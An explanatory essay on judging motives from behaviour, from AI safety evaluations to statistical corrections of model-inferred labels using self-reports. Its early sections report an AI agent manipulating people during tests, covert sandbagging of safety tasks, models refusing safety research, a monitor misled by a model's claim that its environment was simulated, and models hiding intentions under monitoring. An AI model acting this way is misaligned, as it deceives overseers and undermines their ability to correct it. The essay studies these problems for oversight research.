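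The situation explains some of this. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and said this had pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. The testers hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, since they thought alignment training made that instruction unnecessary. Someone who inferred a malicious character from the transcripts alone would neglect these circumstances, as Jones and Harris's readers neglected the fact that the essays were assigned.

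The institute separated the agent's conduct from its motive. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research, it said that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Its analysis up to then was mixed, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) returned to the model's reasons in October. Well before that, the institute could say that the behavior was possible, sustained and new, which is true whatever the model believed.

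### Covert underperformance

A model can also deliberately do a task badly without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model's safety report, that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging. The publication Transformer quotes this admission and reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks "it doesn't like".

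Williams worries that Astra does some safety work badly, which is a claim about conduct, and that it dislikes the work, which is a claim about motive. Researchers can test the claim about conduct by giving a model the same tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as something else. If the model did worse when the tasks were described as safety research, researchers would know that the description mattered, but not why. The model might dislike safety research, or it might have ethical doubts about a particular task, such as teaching another model to evade monitors.

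The same doubt can lead a model to refuse openly or to underperform silently, but the researcher can respond only if it refuses. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part. Developers can require a model to disclose work it left unfinished without first determining whether it acted from conscience or hostility.

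### Judges that rewrite their reasons

Developers use language models as judges of other models because nobody can read millions of transcripts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect such judges' verdicts and explanations. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries that a single language model had written to have the same meaning. The researchers labelled one summary in each pair as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, and sometimes swapped the labels.

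Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation often changed. In these cases, Mistral-7B's explanations matched the false labels about 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 25% to 35% of the time, while the other three judges stayed at 10% or below. The paper also reports that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of that effect is doubtful because, by the paper's formula, the explanations would be nearly opposite in meaning, which is odd for two comments on the same summaries.

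When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Proof-Before-Preference, a method in which the judge first writes notes supported by quotations and then has to base its scores on them without editing them, reduced this to between 5% and 22%. These rates would probably be lower for summaries that clearly differ in quality, since a verdict between equally good summaries is easy to reverse. Tapwal and colleagues also studied only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

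A transcript may contain the model's own defense of its actions, which influences a judge of motive more strongly than a label does. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The experiment with summaries suggests that a judge could reduce this influence by listing what the model did and whom it affected before reading the model's reasons, though the experiment did not test this on transcripts.

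### Turning internal activity into text

Some newer tools examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Natural language autoencoders describe this activity at a given moment in a paragraph of text. In its September assessment, Anthropic used them with a second tool, which measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. Anthropic warned that the autoencoders "can confabulate" and treated a result as meaningful when both tools indicated similar concepts. The results for Mythos 5 weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

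Anthropic still trusts these tools less than what models write in their reasoning and in answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting such text. Written reasoning had misled the company in July, so ranking the tools below it is only a modest endorsement.

An autoencoder's paragraph is still a third-party label, although its evidence comes from inside the model. To measure how often these paragraphs are right, researchers need cases with a known internal state, which are as scarce as the examples that deception detectors need. They can plant a fact or a hidden instruction and check whether the autoencoder detects it. Success would show that the autoencoder can detect what a model is representing, which is easier than detecting what the model is trying to achieve. For example, "This host is real" might appear in the internal activity of both a model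 about to stop and a model about to attack.

### Verdicts as rewards

Developers may be tempted to train on these verdicts by penalizing a model whenever a judge finds a bad motive. In simple form, the reward would be

*R* = task score − λ*V*,

where *V* is 1 if the judge finds a bad motive and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model can avoid the penalty by losing the motive or by losing the signs that the judge looks for, and the formula rewards both equally. The loan model did the second when it stopped mentioning nationality but continued to discriminate. Summerfield and colleagues cite a similar result for written reasoning, in which models under monitoring apparently learned to leave their true intentions out.

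Many flags would also be wrong if the motive is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes involve deception, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 deceptive episodes and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the penalties would be undeserved. If the judge tends to flag models that express doubts about a task, training would teach them to hide those doubts.

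Targeting a model's conduct is usually safer than targeting the goals attributed to it. Apollo Research reports that training against covert actions reduced them from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Rare cases of serious misbehavior remained. Calling an action "covert" still requires some interpretation, but less than calling it "scheming", because an evaluator can compare what the model did with what it reported.

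Developers who keep judgments about a model's motives out of the reward formula can still use them to decide what to investigate. But keeping them out isn't quite enough to avoid selecting for whatever satisfies the judge. A team also does this if it retrains a model repeatedly and releases the first version the judge clears.

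## How can a few first-party reports correct many inferred labels?

Self-reports from a small random sample of actors can correct totals based on thousands of inferred labels, though they don't show which labels outside the sample are wrong. Adding more inferred labels can't correct those totals if all the labels share a bias.

### More labels, same mistake

Suppose a model marks each session on a shopping site as "frustrated" or "not frustrated", and the company wants to know how common frustration is. Some of the model's mistakes are haphazard. It calls one calm user frustrated and misses a frustrated one, and over thousands of sessions such errors largely cancel in the total. A bias doesn't cancel, because it pushes the same way each time, as when the model takes every quick exit for a sign of annoyance. For the estimated share of frustrated sessions,

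expected squared error = bias² + (variance of one label) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of sessions. Collecting more sessions shrinks only the second term. If the model finds frustration in 30% of sessions and the true figure is 18%, the margin of error is 0.9 points with 10,000 sessions and 0.09 with a million. The estimate is 12 points too high in both cases, and the bigger dataset makes it look more trustworthy.

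Adding labellers runs into a similar limit. If *k* labellers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined vote carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at zero, nine labellers count as nine. With ρ at 0.39 they count as 2.2, and no number of them would count as more than 2.6.

### Do language models share their mistakes?

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related (whether one followed from the other, for instance). A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong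 9.1% of the time. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent by the same measure. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Even accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance, and together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even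 when the models came from different companies.

Most of these tests have little to do with interpreting what people mean or think. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) is a closer case. In it, 20 combinations of model and prompt judged whether replies to YouTube videos were rational, and they agreed more with one another than with human coders. The human labels showed no significant link between rational replies and satirical videos, while the labels from all 20 combinations showed a positive one. Picking the labeller with the best F1 score, the usual safeguard, would have made the distortion worse.

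Some evidence suggests that models don't always share the same errors. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models agreed with one another less than human coders did on every feature studied. How much error models share evidently depends on the task, and none of these studies measured it against the actor's own account. A team that labels intentions therefore has to measure shared error in its own data.

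### Asking 200 users

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 sessions "frustrated". The company picks 200 sessions at random and asks those users whether they were frustrated.

| | User: frustrated | User: not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: frustrated | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Label: not frustrated | 8 | 132 | 140 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The label is wrong in 40 cases, of which 32 are false alarms and 8 are misses. If there had been 20 of each, the model would still have got the overall share right, but the extra false alarms make its estimate too high.

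Overwriting the model's label wherever a user has answered corrects only those labels. In the example, it changes 40 of the 10,000 labels and lowers the estimate only from 30% to 29.8%, because the labels for the other 9,800 sessions are still biased. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of annotating text with language models, includes this approach among those it compares.

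Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the 200 answers to estimate the bias and subtract it from the whole. Counting "frustrated" as 1 and "not frustrated" as 0,

corrected share = (share labelled frustrated in all sessions) − (average of label minus answer in the sample)

= 0.30 − (32 − 8) / 200 = 0.18.

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty of both terms:

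1.96 × √(variance of (label − answer) / 200 + variance of label / 10,000)

= 1.96 × √(0.1856 / 200 + 0.21 / 10,000) ≈ 0.06.

So the corrected estimate is 18%, give or take 6 points. The uncorrected interval, 29.1% to 30.9%, misses it entirely.

The method makes no assumption about how good the labeller is, but the labeller must not have learned from the 200 answers. A team can't, for example, adjust its prompt until the labels match these users' answers and then use the same answers to measure the bias. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) works out how to divide scarce answers between improving the labeller and correcting it, using each answer only once. The calculation predates language models, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

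### Are the 10,000 labels worth using?

The 200 answers alone also give 18% (36 out of 200), with a margin of 5.3 points, smaller than 6. In this example the company would have done better to ignore the model, because its labels are so noisy that subtracting their errors adds more uncertainty than the extra 9,800 sessions remove.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the labels count. At λ = 0 the method uses only the answers, and at λ = 1 it is the original correction. The best λ, about 0.40 here, is the covariance of label and answer divided by slightly more than the variance of the label.

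| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labels, uncorrected | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 200 answers alone | 18% | 12.7% to 23.3% |
| Labels corrected by answers | 18% | 12.0% to 24.0% |
| The same, with λ = 0.40 | 18% | 13.3% to 22.7% |

With the weight, the 10,000 inferred labels are only as useful as about 60 more first-party answers, which still helps if asking is expensive. Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

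The weight also has to be estimated from the same few answers, and a bad estimate can do harm. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for data following a bell curve, the weighted method beats the answers alone only if labels and answers correlate above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of answers. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 answers and 0.07 with 200. The example's correlation of 0.49 is well above both values, though the threshold is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found such corrections unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

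### When some users are likelier to be asked

A company may want to question more of the users who left abruptly, or to know whether frustration is commoner on phones than on laptops. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows both. It gives each session a corrected value,

corrected value = prediction + (asked / chance of being asked) × (answer − prediction),

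where "asked" is 1 if the user answered and 0 otherwise. The prediction comes from a small model that uses the inferred label and anything else known about the session. To keep the example simple, let the prediction be the label itself. Each user had a 2% chance of being asked, so each correction counts 50 times. A false alarm becomes 1 − 50 = −49 and a miss becomes 50. These values make no sense for a single session, but their average is (3,000 − 32 × 50 + 8 × 50) / 10,000, or 18% again. An analyst can put them into a regression in place of the labels.

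The researchers must know each session's chance of selection, and that chance must never be zero. OPeRA's random pop-ups come close to meeting these conditions, but none of the listed questions is about closed windows, so researchers couldn't use the answers to correct the label that matters most in the shopping studies.

Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90% accurate and found that, without correction, 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on real datasets, using 100 trusted labels for each. On an emotion task where the model was 70% accurate, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 67% of the time and the corrected ones 94%. The correction slightly increased the average error, from 2.9 points to 3.2, so it mainly made the stated uncertainty more accurate. On a toxic language task, where the model performed much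 worse, the correction cut the error from 34.9 points to 4.9.

### Correcting the training itself

A model in training minimizes its loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, and researchers can correct that average in the same way:

corrected loss = loss on all inferred labels + (loss on the actors' answers − loss on the inferred labels for those same actors).

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) was an early version of this idea. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to training chatbots on preferences between answers. They point out that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels doesn't generally remove the bias. They report that their method gives results close to those from training only on human labels.

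This correction makes training unstable because a handful of answers carry enormous weight. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that unless the inferred labels track the true ones perfectly, the number of human labels limits how far the noise can fall, however many inferred labels are added. Their method accepts some bias to reduce noise, and relies more on the human labels when the inferred ones look worse. They report better results than earlier corrections, with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

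These experiments used preferences and mathematics problems, not motives. The method should work well for a yes-or-no label such as "frustrated". It is harder to apply to written reasons, because the loss would count every difference in wording between the shopper's sentence and the model's as an error.

### Separate fields

All of these corrections need the inferred label and the actor's answer for the same session, so a dataset that replaces one with the other destroys the evidence of bias. Egami and colleagues treat the inferred label, the trusted label and whether anyone collected the trusted one as three separate variables. A shopping dataset could do likewise:

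| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed action | Closed the window |
| Inferred label | Frustrated |
| Labeller | Model, version and prompt |
| What the labeller saw | The whole session |
| User's answer | Not asked |
| Chance of being asked | 2% |

The prompt belongs in the record because, in Stolwijk and colleagues' study, both the model and the instructions changed how many replies counted as rational. If a labeller is later found to be biased, a team can find and replace its labels. Storing the record takes little effort, but protecting the privacy of users' answers and keeping the fields separate later take more. If a developer combines the action and the reason in one training text, as the shopping and computer-use studies did, a model trained on that text learns both as fact.

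### Weighted explanations

The 200 answers also show how often the labels are right. Of the 60 users labelled frustrated, 28 (47%) agreed. Of the 140 others, 8 (6%) said they were frustrated. The file could store these rates in place of the labels, with "frustrated 0.47, not frustrated 0.53" for users labelled frustrated and "frustrated 0.06, not frustrated 0.94" for the rest. Across all 10,000 sessions, the frustrated weights add up to 1,800 users, which is the corrected 18%.

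The same approach works when an action has several possible reasons, such as disliking the products, comparing prices or being interrupted. But it takes many more answers, because each reason needs enough of them to set its weight. Votes from several language models cost less to collect, but they give poor weights if the models share their mistakes. Training also takes more compute, because the model has to learn from several explanations per action. A weight of 0.47 is also an average over everyone with that label, including the user who typed an angry message and the one who just left quickly.

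### Room for "unknown"

If the record contains almost no evidence, no set of weights helps, and "unknown" is the accurate label. People don't necessarily overuse that option. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), annotators who could answer "maybe" still gave clear verdicts about 80% of the time. Language models may need more help to use it, since they rarely chose "unrecognizable" in the emotion study. Disagreement among models is one possible sign that the evidence is too weak for a label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, found that models tend to disagree on the same texts that divide careful human coders. Disagreement won't flag cases where every model is confidently wrong.

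An "unknown" option can also hide real information. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that judges allowed to declare a tie may record moderate differences in quality as ties. With intentions, the greater danger is dropping the unknown cases. It is harder to explain why a user left quietly than why a user sent an angry message, so a dataset without the unknowns would exaggerate the share of users who are angry.

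### Who answers, and who can't

The corrections assume that the people who answer are a random sample, which random invitations don't guarantee. If half of the frustrated users in the example ignore the question and everyone else replies, the corrected estimate drops from 18% to about 15%. The company could notice that only 25% of those who replied had the label "frustrated", compared with 30% overall, but it couldn't detect people who stayed silent for reasons unrelated to their labels. Answers from last year or from a different site have a similar weakness. Xia and colleagues reweight such samples, which works only if the researchers can estimate how the two groups differ. Small groups are also a problem, because 200 answers include only about 10 from a group that makes up 5% of users.

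Self-reports are also biased, and the correction carries their biases into the result. If polite users deny being frustrated, 18% is accurate only as an estimate of how many users would admit to frustration. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) argues more generally that such corrections are relative to the reference labels, which need their own justification.

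Some actors can't be asked what they intended, such as the people behind old or anonymous logs. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a method for these cases that combines several imperfect labels and needs no trusted ones. It makes stronger assumptions about the labels' errors than methods that use trusted labels, and those assumptions are hard to check without answers from the actors. An AI system can always be asked, but its answer may be no more reliable than an outsider's guess.
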